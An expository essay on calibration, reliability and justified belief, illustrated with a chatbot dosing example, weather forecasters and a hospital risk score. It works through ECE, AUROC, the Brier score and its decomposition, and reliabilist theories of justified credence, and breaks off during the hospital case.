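# Calibration and reliability as tests of whether an AI output is warranted or merely useful

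## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Researchers measure calibration and reliability to find out how far people should trust a source of predictions or answers. A source is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true. Reliability is a looser term, which engineers and philosophers use differently. Both ideas predate AI. Meteorologists check the calibration of rain forecasts, and philosophers who study knowledge and belief have long argued over whether coming from a reliable source is enough to justify a belief. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have made this argument practical, because people now act on answers they cannot easily check.

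Take a parent who asks a chatbot how much fever syrup to give a child of 20 kilograms. The chatbot answers ten millilitres, the parent measures out ten millilitres, and the fever comes down. Someone looking back could make four claims about that answer:

- It was true: ten millilitres is the right dose.
- It helped: the child fared better than she would have without it.
- The parent was justified in believing it.
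- The chatbot believed it, and was justified in doing so.

An answer can easily have some of these properties without the others. The answer could be true but no help if the parent already had the leaflet open. A false answer could still help, since a dose somewhat below the right one may bring a fever down. A parent who took the right dose from a horoscope would have a true belief that helped the child, but no justification for it.

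The horoscope reader lacks warrant, which is whatever makes a belief right to hold, rather than merely true or convenient. A belief is justified when someone properly holds it, whether or not it is true. Both warrant and justification come in degrees. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman compares a man who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards with one who glimpses it far off. Both believe that they saw a goat, but the nearer man's belief is more justified. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman counts perception, memory and good reasoning among such processes, and excludes wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation.

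### The user's belief and the system's belief

Whether the parent is justified and whether the chatbot is justified are different questions. A thermometer has no beliefs, yet a person who reads a good one can be justified in believing that the room is at 19 degrees. A chatbot could likewise have no beliefs and still give its users justified ones. Conversely, a stranger on a train may know the right dose because she is a paediatric pharmacist, while the parent who overhears her, and knows nothing of her training, has little reason to take her word. Both questions recur in the cases that follow, and an argument that settles one may not settle the other.

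They are connected in one way, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a case from Sanford Goldberg in which an informant forms a belief in a way that falls just short of justification and passes it on to a listener, who handles the testimony faultlessly. Goldberg holds that the listener's belief is still unjustified, because its justification depends partly on how reliable the informant's thinking was. If he is right, and if a chatbot counts as an informant, nobody can judge whether the parent's belief is justified by looking at the parent alone.

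Whether a chatbot can have beliefs depends on what a belief is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs when an observer can predict its complicated behaviour simply and fairly accurately by crediting it with beliefs and desires. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would qualify. Functionalists define a belief by its causal role, as a state that perception and inference typically produce and that combines with desires to produce action. Normativists hold that a belief is by its nature defective if it is false or unjustified, and some of them require that the believer be able to revise it rationally. A chatbot could more easily meet Dennett's test than the normativists'.

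Empirical researchers can proceed without settling the dispute. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) assesses whether a model's outputs fit an underlying belief state from which an observer could predict them, and concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises a 2025 proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, who would not attribute a belief on the strength of a single verbal report and ask for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

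### Believing, accepting and faring better

To accept a claim is to use it as a basis for work or action without believing it. Suppose no pharmacy is open at half past two in the morning, and the parent doubts the chatbot but measures out the ten millilitres anyway. That parent has accepted the chatbot's answer.

Philosophers have given more than one account of acceptance. Bas van Fraassen developed his for scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, on his view, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits herself to doing her research within it. A theory is empirically adequate if what it says about observable things is true. The scientist need not believe in the unobservable entities the theory describes.

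L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief from acceptance differently in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). William Alston quotes his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. For Cohen, belief that p is a disposition to feel it true that p when the question comes up, and a person simply finds herself with it. Acceptance is a policy of including p among one's premises, "whether or not one feels it to be true that p". Van Fraassen's scientist still believes that her theory fits everything observable, whereas Cohen's accepter need not feel any such conviction. Cohen also asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. Alston illustrates acceptance without belief with a defensive captain in American football, who lines up his players to meet a run through the middle because he thinks it the likeliest play,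 though he is far from sure that it is coming. Michael Bratman gives an example of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but may decline to accept that it is until she has checked, because the stakes are high.

The distinction has two consequences for AI. First, if people act on a system's outputs and do well as a result, that is weak evidence that they believe the outputs, and even weaker evidence that they would be justified in believing them. Second, under Cohen's definition of belief, a chatbot that feels nothing has no beliefs, no matter how consistently it reasons from a claim.

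Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Philosophers usually measure them by betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open, so her credence that it is open is 0.75. A person can have a high credence in something without believing it. The holder of one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the outcome as unsettled. When a chatbot attaches "90%" to an answer, it is unclear whether the figure expresses a credence, let alone a belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* reports Freedman and Toni's 2025 conclusion that models could not state their credences in a way that obeyed the basic axioms of probability.

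Usefulness is how much better a person fares by acting on an output than without it:

usefulness = outcome with the output − outcome without it

The unit for measuring usefulness depends on the case, and may be hours of fever, patients saved or weeks of laboratory work. The comparison with what the person could have done without the AI matters as much as the unit, because an accurate dose is almost useless to a parent who could have read it off the bottle.

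### The measures

Suppose a tester asks the chatbot 100 dosage questions, notes the confidence attached to each answer and marks the answers right or wrong. The chatbot gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 48 of these are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 are right.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. In symbols, a system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

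P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

The chatbot meets this condition exactly at 60%, because 24 of 40 is 0.6. It is overconfident at 90%, because 48 of 60 is 0.8.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** turns such gaps into one number. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

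ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N is the total number of answers, accₖ is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and confₖ is the group's average confidence. For the chatbot, ECE = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of 0.

**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, carries more confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half:

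AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. The chatbot's 72 right and 28 wrong answers form 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 of them, and 960 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62.

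The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes make the score much worse. The chatbot's score over all 100 answers is 0.198.

These measures can rank the same two systems in different orders. For example, a second chatbot might give the same 100 answers but attach 72% confidence to each.

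| | Confidence of 90% or 60% | Confidence always 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 72 | 72 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.202 |

The second chatbot is perfectly calibrated but gives the parent no hint about which answers to doubt. Its Brier score is slightly worse than the first chatbot's, because that score combines calibration with discrimination.

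These numbers also don't measure usefulness, which depends on what is at stake. Suppose acting on a right answer gains one unit, acting on a wrong one loses two, and ignoring an answer neither gains nor loses anything. The first chatbot's 90% answers are right 80% of the time, so acting on them brings an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units each. Its 60% answers are right 60% of the time, so acting on them brings an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 units each. On average, the parent gains by following the 90% answers, even though their confidence is inflated, and loses by following the 60% answers, even though their confidence is exactly right.

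**Consistency** is giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question, so one pass through the 100 questions cannot reveal it. A simple measure takes m runs of one question and counts the pairs of runs that agree:

consistency = agreeing pairs / (m(m − 1)/2)

If eight runs out of ten give ten millilitres and two give fifteen, 29 of the 45 pairs of runs agree and consistency is about 0.64. If all ten runs give fifteen, consistency is 1, but the child gets too much syrup every time.

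### Two senses of reliability

Epistemologists use "reliability" to mean a tendency to produce truths, while engineers use it to mean dependable performance across runs and conditions. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) complain that some writers on language models equate reliability with agreement between model and human, some equate it with accuracy, and many never define it. Their own definition is close to the engineers'. They ask a model to judge the same set of answers 100 times, changing only the random seed, and compute McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. It estimates how much of the variation in repeated judgments reflects one underlying judgment rather than noise.

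A system can have either kind of reliability without the other. The chatbot that gives fifteen millilitres on every run, however the parent words the question, is stable but a bad source of truths. An engineer who counts correctness as part of performance would not call it reliable, but Schroeder and Wood-Doughty allow that a reliable model can be consistently wrong. A chatbot that answers every dosage question correctly on nine runs out of ten and gives a stray number on the tenth does well by the epistemologist's standard, because its answers are mostly true. A hospital could still reasonably refuse to install it, because the same question about the same child sometimes brings a different dose.

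Calibration does not fix this. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty describe a model that evaluates a tumour-detecting system and gives different verdicts on different runs, each with an accurate confidence score. Doctors who receive these verdicts still do not know which to follow.

### Whether behaviour is enough

A tester can compute any of these measures from a log of questions, answers and stated confidences, plus the correct answers where the measure requires them. Such tests are behavioural criteria, which assess a system's outputs and their record without considering how or why the system produced them. The cases that follow examine whether these criteria can separate justified belief from output that is merely useful. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) illustrates the difficulty, since it treats warrant as a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly and then proposes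 a behavioural test as a substitute.

Two chatbots could have identical logs, and therefore the same scores on every measure, while choosing drug doses in different ways. One looks up each drug in a formulary and calculates the dose. The other picks whichever number past users liked best, and those users happened to like the correct ones.

One starting position is that a good enough record is all that justification amounts to. This allows for the fact that people cannot defend much of what they properly believe. Goldman gives the example of someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has since forgotten it. She may be unable to justify the belief when asked, but it is still justified. A theory that required her to give reasons would count it as unjustified. The position also explains justification in terms of truth and frequency, without relying on a notion such as "good evidence"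 that needs just as much explanation. Finally, outsiders can inspect a record more easily than they can inspect understanding.

Goldman requires somewhat more than a record, because he thinks a belief's justification depends on the process that caused it. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth as a result of utterly confused reasoning. The belief could not have been false, but Nelson is still not justified in holding it. Goldman leaves open whether a process must be reliable only in what actually happens or also in realistic circumstances that never arise. A reliabilist can therefore ask whether users' tastes would still match the correct dose if a new drug came out. Anyone who offers a calibration score as proof that an output deserves belief needs either the stricter claim that only the record matters or an argument that the record reveals the process behind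 the output.

The opposing position is that justification also needs reasons, understanding or a proper aim. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2025) defends a version of it. Hila says people have reflective justification when they understand the basis on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources. Hila argues that LLMs meet the reliabilist standard but not the reflective one, because they transmit information whose grounds were already established. On this account, only reflective justification produces knowledge, and people who give up understanding for reliably correct results lower the epistemic standing of their own beliefs. Others would require a proper aim. Shah and Velleman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the normativists, hold that to think of an attitude as a belief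 is to think of it as governed by a standard of truth. The choice made by the chatbot that picks the popular number is governed by popularity rather than truth, even when that number is correct.

The two sides disagree less about the parent's belief than they seem to. Hila allows people to rely on a source whose reliability they have evaluated, so a parent who has read a sound test of the chatbot can take its record as a reason to believe its answer. They disagree about a parent who has read no such test and blindly trusts a highly reliable chatbot. A reliabilist can call that belief justified, and critics reply with cases of reliable sources that the believer has no reason to trust. The two sides still disagree widely about the chatbot's own belief, because a test report read by the parent doesn't give the chatbot reasons, understanding or an aim.

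## A weather forecaster who is calibrated but knows nothing about tomorrow

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to score forecasts when Brier (1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He was worried about forecasters "playing the system". A forecaster might announce something other than what she expected, because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect her score than to analyse the weather.

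She cannot expect to gain by doing this under the Brier score. Suppose she thinks that the probability of rain is p but announces x. The penalty she should expect is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

She cannot change p(1 − p), and the other part is zero only if she announces the probability she believes, x = p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Brier tried the score on ten real forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. He counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure. With his figures halved, the forecaster scored 0.095, while someone who announced 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Brier also warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Judging that also requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each probability, and forecasts near 0% or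 100% are generally the most useful.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose it rains in a town on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives 60% on 40 days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B distinguishes days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts that make this difference visible. Group the days by the forecast they received. Let fₖ be the forecast for group k, nₖ the number of days in the group, ōₖ the share of them that were wet, and ō the share of all N days that were wet. Then

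Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ōₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The calibration term, Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ōₖ)², measures how far the forecasts lie from the frequencies that followed them. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", a word that philosophers and engineers use differently. Resolution, Σₖ (nₖ/N)(ōₖ − ō)², measures how far the observed frequency in each group lies from the overall frequency, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty, ō(1 − ō), depends only on the weather.

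The formula follows from two steps. The forecast is the same for every day in a group, so the group's average squared error is (fₖ − ōₖ)² plus the variance of its outcomes, ōₖ(1 − ōₖ). The average variance within groups is the variance over all days, ō(1 − ō), minus the variance between the group averages, which is the resolution.

For Forecaster B, resolution is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06. Forecaster A has only one group, whose average is the overall average, so A's resolution is 0. The table also includes Forecaster C, who sorts the days as B does but gives more extreme probabilities.

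| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast on B's 40 wetter days | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Forecast on the other 60 days | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.172 |

C is the worst calibrated of the three but has a better Brier score than A. Brier reported on a real forecaster like C. In 85 forecasts, it rained only half the time when he put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when he put it below 20%.

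C's forecasts are also easier to fix than A's. Anyone with C's record can recover B's forecasts by reading "80%" as 60% and "0%" as 10%. A always gives the same number, so relabelling it cannot separate wet days from dry ones. Zhu and Ebert point out that, in general, statistical correction can repair calibration after the fact but cannot add resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines the calibration and resolution terms using this kind of correction. C's calibration term is C's score minus the score after relabelling, 0.172 − 0.15 = 0.022. C's resolution is the score for always announcing the base rate minus the score after relabelling, 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06.

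*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives calibration and resolution terms for proper scores in general, not only for squared error, and proves that a better-informed forecaster does better on resolution.

Usefulness here can be measured in money. Suppose a market trader can cover her stall for £40, and loses £100 of stock if it rains on an uncovered stall. Covering pays only when the chance of rain is above 40%. If she follows A she never covers, and loses £3,000 over the 100 days. If she follows B she covers on 40 days for £1,600 and loses £600 on the six wet days that B rated at 10%, a total of £2,200. A trader who already knew how often it rains would also have lost £3,000 without any forecast, so B is worth £800 to her and A is worth nothing. (What calibration does guarantee to someone who acts on a forecast is a matter for the hospital case.)

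### Calibration without meteorology

Forecaster A needs to know how often it rains in the town. Three theorems from the 1980s and 1990s show that a forecaster can know even less and still expect to be calibrated, or in some cases achieve it.

Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be well calibrated. A coherent Bayesian has credences that obey the axioms of probability, and she revises them by conditioning on what she learns. Suppose she learns each day's weather before forecasting the next. By her own credences, each day on which she forecasts a 60% chance of rain has a 60% chance of being wet, so she expects the gap between forecast and outcome to average zero over those days. A version of the law of large numbers then implies that she must be certain the share of wet days among them will approach 60% if there are enough of them. The same holds for any subset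 of days that she can pick out in advance using what she knows, such as days after rain.

This certainty rests entirely on her own beliefs. Suppose Forecaster A is coherent and sees a barometer every morning, which falls before each of B's 40 wetter days. If A still forecasts 30%, A must regard the barometer as irrelevant and be sure that about 30% of the days with a falling barometer will be wet, when in fact 60% are. Dawid found the result uncomfortable because real forecasters often discover that they are miscalibrated, and a coherent Bayesian must assign that discovery a probability of zero.

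Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. For any such method, there is a sequence in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry whenever the forecast is 50% or more. Both the low and the high forecasts are then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however long the method runs. This sequence exists because the past determines each forecast, so the weather can be chosen to contradict it.

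Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising her forecasts. With a suitable method, she will in the long run be as close to calibrated as she likes for any sequence of weather. The weather may depend on her method and the odds she uses, but not on that day's random draw. Foster later published a shorter proof, and the steps below follow its central idea.

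1. The forecaster restricts herself to a list of forecasts, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each forecast on the list she keeps a balance, which is the number of wet days that have followed it minus the number there should have been. If she has said 60% on 100 days and 80 were wet, the balance at 60% is +20. If she has said 70% on 100 days and 60 were wet, the balance at 70% is −10. She is calibrated when all the balances are small compared with the number of days.
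3. The balance at 0% can never be negative, and the balance at 100% can never be positive. Somewhere on the list there must therefore be two neighbours where the lower forecast has a balance of zero or more and the higher one has a balance of zero or less. Here they are 60% and 70%.
4. She draws lots between these neighbours, favouring the one with the smaller balance. With balances of +20 and −10, she says 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3.
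5. Her overall error is the sum of the squared balances, which for these two is 400 + 100 = 500. If she simply said 60%, a wet day would add about 16 to this sum. If she simply said 70%, a dry day would add about 14. When she draws lots, the expected addition is about 1.4 if the day is wet and 1.8 if it is dry. The harm that either kind of weather does at one forecast nearly cancels the good it does at the other.
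6. To stay miscalibrated by some fixed amount, she would need the sum of squares to keep growing in proportion to the square of the number of days. The lots hold it to a much slower growth, and what is left over shrinks as she puts more forecasts on the list. With a fine enough list and enough days, her calibration error comes as close to zero as she wants.

In these steps, the forecaster looks only at her own past forecasts and what followed them, not at pressure, cloud or season. On a given morning she may say 70% rather than 60% only because of a random draw, so it is hard to see her forecast as a credence, even though her record would pass a calibration test.

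### Whether calibration can justify a credence

Goldman's original reliabilism concerns beliefs that are true or false. A credence of 0.3 in rain is neither, so a reliabilist about credences needs a substitute for truth. In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang rejects the proposal that a credence succeeds whenever the proposition it concerns is true. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days, but we give rain a credence of 0.51 every day for a month, and it rains all month. Each credence would count as a success, even though it is far too low given what we know.

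In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey imagined someone who habitually concludes, on seeing a yellow toadstool, that it is unwholesome. Taking this habit for granted, he argued that the person's best degree of belief in that conclusion equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Forecaster A passes Ramsey's test, because A habitually treats every day alike and 30% is the best number for someone with that habit. But the test applies only to the number, not to whether A should treat every day alike, because Ramsey took the habit for granted.

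*Reliability for degrees of belief* (Dunn, 2015) develops Ramsey's suggestion into an account of reliability. A process that produces credences is perfectly reliable if it is calibrated, both in what actually happens and in nearby circumstances that might have arisen. Dunn rejects the Brier score as an alternative measure because a process can do as well as its evidence permits and still score poorly. A process that assigns 0.95 to propositions of which 95% are true scores 0.0475. One that assigns 0.5 to propositions of which half are true scores a worse 0.25, even if no one could do better with the same evidence.

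By this standard A is exactly as reliable as B. Dunn accepts verdicts of this kind. He compares a process that assigns 0.7 to all of 100 propositions with one that assigns 0.5 to some and 0.9 to others, where all these numbers match the frequencies. He rates both as perfectly reliable and uses a separate measure, refinement, to record that the varied forecasts are more informative. Lower refinement scores are better, and the constant process gets 0.21 against 0.17 for the other. (When a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, refinement equals the Brier score, so A would get 0.21 and B 0.15.)

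The randomising forecaster is a harder case for anyone who wants calibration to justify credences. Foster and Vohra's method stays approximately calibrated on every sequence of weather, and therefore in every nearby circumstance. If the climate were wetter, A's habit would make A miscalibrated, but the randomising forecaster would adjust. She is therefore more robustly reliable than A, in Dunn's sense, although she knows even less about rain.

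*What is justified credence?* (Pettigrew 2018) reports that Dunn suspects reliability is only one of several virtues that a justified credence needs. An earlier version of the paper traces this caution to what it calls the Graining Problem. Suppose an urn holds 50 white balls and 50 black ones, numbered 1 to 100, and someone draws ball 73 and can see that it is white. One way of forming a credence uses only the number, and assigns 0.5 to the ball's being white. Another also uses the colour, and assigns 1. Both are calibrated, but a person who has seen that the ball is white and still has a credence of 0.5 does not seem justified.

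### Adding the evidence

Tang's answer is to make justification depend on the grounds for a credence. A ground is a psychological state that the person takes into account, such as a memory or a visual experience. On his account, a credence of x in a proposition is justified if and only if

- it rests on some ground, and the objective probability of the proposition given that ground is about x; and
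- the person has no more inclusive ground given which that probability is noticeably different from x.

Tang uses "objective probability" to mean how often such credences would be in propositions that are true, over a hypothetical run of similar cases. This version of reliabilism is called indicator reliabilism because its test is whether the ground is a good indicator of the truth.

Tang reaches this position after rejecting calibration, using a case much like Forecaster A's. A forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days in the long run, and reports 20% every day without looking at the latest data. Tang also rejects a theory on which a credence is justified when the process that produces it has a low average Brier score. Someone who sees only a silhouette that may be a horse ought to be unsure, and an intermediate credence could be perfectly justified. But any process that produces intermediate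 credences has an average Brier score above zero, so the theory would never count them as perfectly justified.

Two people could produce Forecaster A's record. One works from a table of past rainfall in a room with no window or instruments. The other has seen the barometer fall and ignores it. On Tang's account, the first is justified in her 30%, but the second is not, because he has a more inclusive ground, given which the probability of rain is 60% on some days and 10% on others. Their logs are identical, like those of the two chatbots that chose doses in different ways, so no one can tell from the logs alone which of them is justified. Even B's success would show only that useful evidence existed, not which of the two had it.

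A third person might keep a cloth over the barometer to avoid ever seeing it. Tang says that credence-forming processes should be sensitive to any relevant evidence available to us, but his formal condition covers only grounds that the person already has. Under a literal reading of that condition, this person is justified. A critic who disagrees has to argue that people have a duty to gather evidence as well as a duty to respect it.

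Pettigrew objects to Tang's second condition for a different reason. Persi rolls a fair die and looks at it. He tells one friend that the number is less than 4 and, separately, that it is greater than 1. He tells a second friend that it is 2 or 3. Both friends ignore him and keep a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, because the die is fair. Their total information is the same, and the probability given that information is 0.5. But the first friend also has "less than 4" as a ground, and the probability given that ground alone is one third. Tang's condition therefore makes her unjustified and the second friend justified, although the two seem to have equal merit.

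Pettigrew proposes two kinds of justification instead. A credence is doxastically justified if it matches the objective probability given the ground it is actually based on. It is propositionally justified if it matches the objective probability given all the grounds the person has. The credence of the forecaster who ignores the barometer is doxastically but not propositionally justified. The credence of the forecaster in the windowless room is justified in both ways.

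### The Connection Problem

With these changes, Pettigrew argues, Dunn's theory and Tang's pick out exactly the same credences. The argument depends on how we identify the process that produced a credence, since many processes could produce the same one. A's forecast might come from the process of saying 30% about this town, or of saying 30% about anywhere. Pettigrew borrows a solution from Juan Comesaña, who defines the process as "assigning this credence to this proposition on this ground". Such a process always produces the same number, so it is calibrated if and only if that number matches how often the proposition is true when the person has that ground, which is Tang's condition.

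Pettigrew thinks both theories still fail to explain why anyone should want justified credences, which he calls the Connection Problem. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who form any credence about rain, so the theories need to explain why matching the objective probability matters when matching this proportion does not. Saying that calibration is valuable in itself does not solve the problem, because calibration is too easy to achieve. Someone who assigns 0.5 to every proposition and to its negation is bound to be calibrated, since exactly one of each pair is true. She is much further from the truth than someone who assigns 0.99 to a single truth and 0.01 to its negation, yet the second person cannot be calibrated.

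His own account starts from accuracy. He holds that the value of a credence lies in being high if the proposition is true and low if it is false. A credence is justified if no other credence would have noticeably better expected accuracy, calculated using objective probabilities given the person's ground. For any continuous and strictly proper score, the best credence is the objective probability itself. The formula for Brier's honest forecaster shows this for squared errors, if p is the objective probability rather than her own opinion. The expected penalty, p(1 − p) + (x − p)², is smallest when x = p. Dunn and Tang would pick the same credences, but on his account the reason to match the probabilities is accuracy.

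The account also lets us measure what Forecaster A lacks. If A has only the rainfall table, p is 0.3 every day and no other forecast would do better. If A has also seen the barometer, p is 0.6 on 40 days, and a 30% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.33 when 0.24 was possible. On the other 60 days, p is 0.1, and A's expected penalty is 0.13 when 0.09 was possible. A's average excess penalty over the 100 days is 0.06, which equals B's resolution, so Murphy's resolution term measures the accuracy that A loses by ignoring the barometer.

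Pettigrew extends the argument to outright belief, following Kenny Easwaran. Suppose a true belief scores R, a false one scores −W, and suspending judgement scores 0. Believing has the best expected score if the probability is above W/(R + W), and disbelieving does if it is below R/(R + W). With R = 1 and W = 2, these thresholds are two thirds and one third. In the windowless room, A should disbelieve in rain every day, and will be right 70 times and wrong 30 times, scoring 70 − 60 = 10. B should disbelieve in rain on the 60 drier days and suspend judgement on the rest, scoring 54 − 12 = 42. B therefore scores much higher than A, although they are equally well calibrated.

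All these theories depend on objective probabilities that nobody can look up. Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, objects that they therefore give little guidance to someone who has to form a credence. His alternative, statistical reliabilism, compares methods by how close they come on average to the objective probabilities, without assuming that anyone knows those probabilities. The statistician chooses a set of candidate models of the world and a measure of performance across them, such as the average error or the worst case. Clifton acknowledges that a credence is then justified only relative to those choices. A's method may well be the best of those that use only past rainfall, but it is no longer the best once the statistician includes methods that use barometer readings.

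### When the measures give conflicting advice

The choice between calibration and the Brier score also affects how people should respond to disagreement. Lam (2013), in *Calibrated probabilities and the epistemology of disagreement*, compares two rules for someone who disagrees with an epistemic peer, a person who is equally reliable. Under the Equal Weight rule she gives the peer's credence as much weight as her own, and under the Stay the Course rule she keeps her own. Lam finds that if calibration is the measure of reliability, peers are common, and following Equal Weight generally makes a person less reliable than staying the course. If the Brier score is the measure, peers are much rarer, and following Equal Weight always makes her more reliable.

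Forecasters A and B show how this can happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, so by that measure they are peers. If they average their forecasts, they announce 45% on the 40 wetter days and 20% on the others. Neither number matches how often it rains on those days, so compromising leaves both forecasters miscalibrated.

By Brier score they are not peers, since A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.15. Their joint forecast scores 0.165, which is better than A alone but worse than B alone. For two forecasts a and b of an outcome o,

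((a + b)/2 − o)² = ½(a − o)² + ½(b − o)² − ¼(a − b)²

The compromise therefore has a better Brier score than the average of A's and B's scores whenever their forecasts differ. If A and B had started with equal scores, both would have improved by compromising. Under a theory that equates justification with calibration, each forecaster should ignore the other to keep a perfect calibration record, which is terrible advice for A.

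Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, tries to combine the reliabilist's concern with the world and the Bayesian's rules for changing one's mind. He complains that, on the theories of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew, a person can break Bayesian rules and still have fully justified credences. Bayesians have a complementary problem, because their rules govern how a person revises her initial credences but put too few limits on which ones she starts with. Someone who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese can follow the rules perfectly and stay certain. Dawid's theorem has the same weakness, since the forecaster's confidence in her calibration comes from her own credences, which may be wildly wrong.

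Beddor measures the reliability of an initial credence by its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations. The best initial credence in rain is then the share of those situations in which it rains. If that share is 30%, Forecaster A's number is an ideal starting point, but keeping it may not be ideal once there is new evidence. Beddor imagines someone who has been indoors all day, where half of the relevantly similar situations are rainy. She looks out of the window, and what she sees correctly indicates whether it is raining 90% of the time. If she keeps her credence of 0.5, her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she moves to 0.9 when it looks rainy and 0.1 when it does not, the expected penalty falls to 0.09. Beddor therefore judges a revised credence by the reliability of the whole revision process rather than by comparing the new credence with the starting share.

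The process must give the same result whenever the person learns the same thing, which excludes a process that assigns 1 to whatever is true. Within that limit, Beddor adapts a theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace to show that, for someone whose initial credences are as reliable as possible, the most reliable process is to condition on the evidence. The proof assumes that she learns only truths and can always tell what she has learned. In the town, the barometer falls on 24 of the 30 wet days and on 40 days in all. If A conditioned on the barometer, A would make the same forecasts as B. When it fell, A's forecast would rise from 0.3 to B's 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 0.6.

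Beddor suggests that a process is reliable enough if it is the most reliable one the person can actually use, which excuses the forecaster in the windowless room. He leaves open whether the relevantly similar situations are those close to the actual world or those in which conditions are normal. That choice can determine whether A's starting point is good. If the 100 days fell in a drought, and rain normally falls on half the days, then 30% is the best initial credence for nearby situations, but in normal ones its average penalty is 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 50%.

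## A hospital risk score that is useful but miscalibrated

Suppose each of 100 patients on a ward may have a dangerous infection. Treating an uninfected patient causes 1 unit of harm, counting side effects and staff time, and leaving an infected patient untreated causes 9. If a patient's risk is p, treating her causes 1 − p units of harm on average, and not treating her causes 9p. Treatment therefore causes less harm on average when her risk is above 10%.

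Of the hospital's 100 patients, 25 have a true risk of 20%, and 5 of them are ill. The other 75 have a true risk of 4%, and 3 of them are ill. The hospital can choose between two risk scores. The flat score gives every patient the base rate of 8%, so it is perfectly calibrated. The two-level score gives 8% to the 25 high-risk patients and 2% to the others, so it understates everyone's risk.

| | Patients treated | Needless treatments | Missed cases | Loss |
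|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat score, at face value | 0 | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| Two-level score, at face value | 0 | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| Two-level score, remapped to 20% and 4% | 25 | 20 | 3 | 47 |

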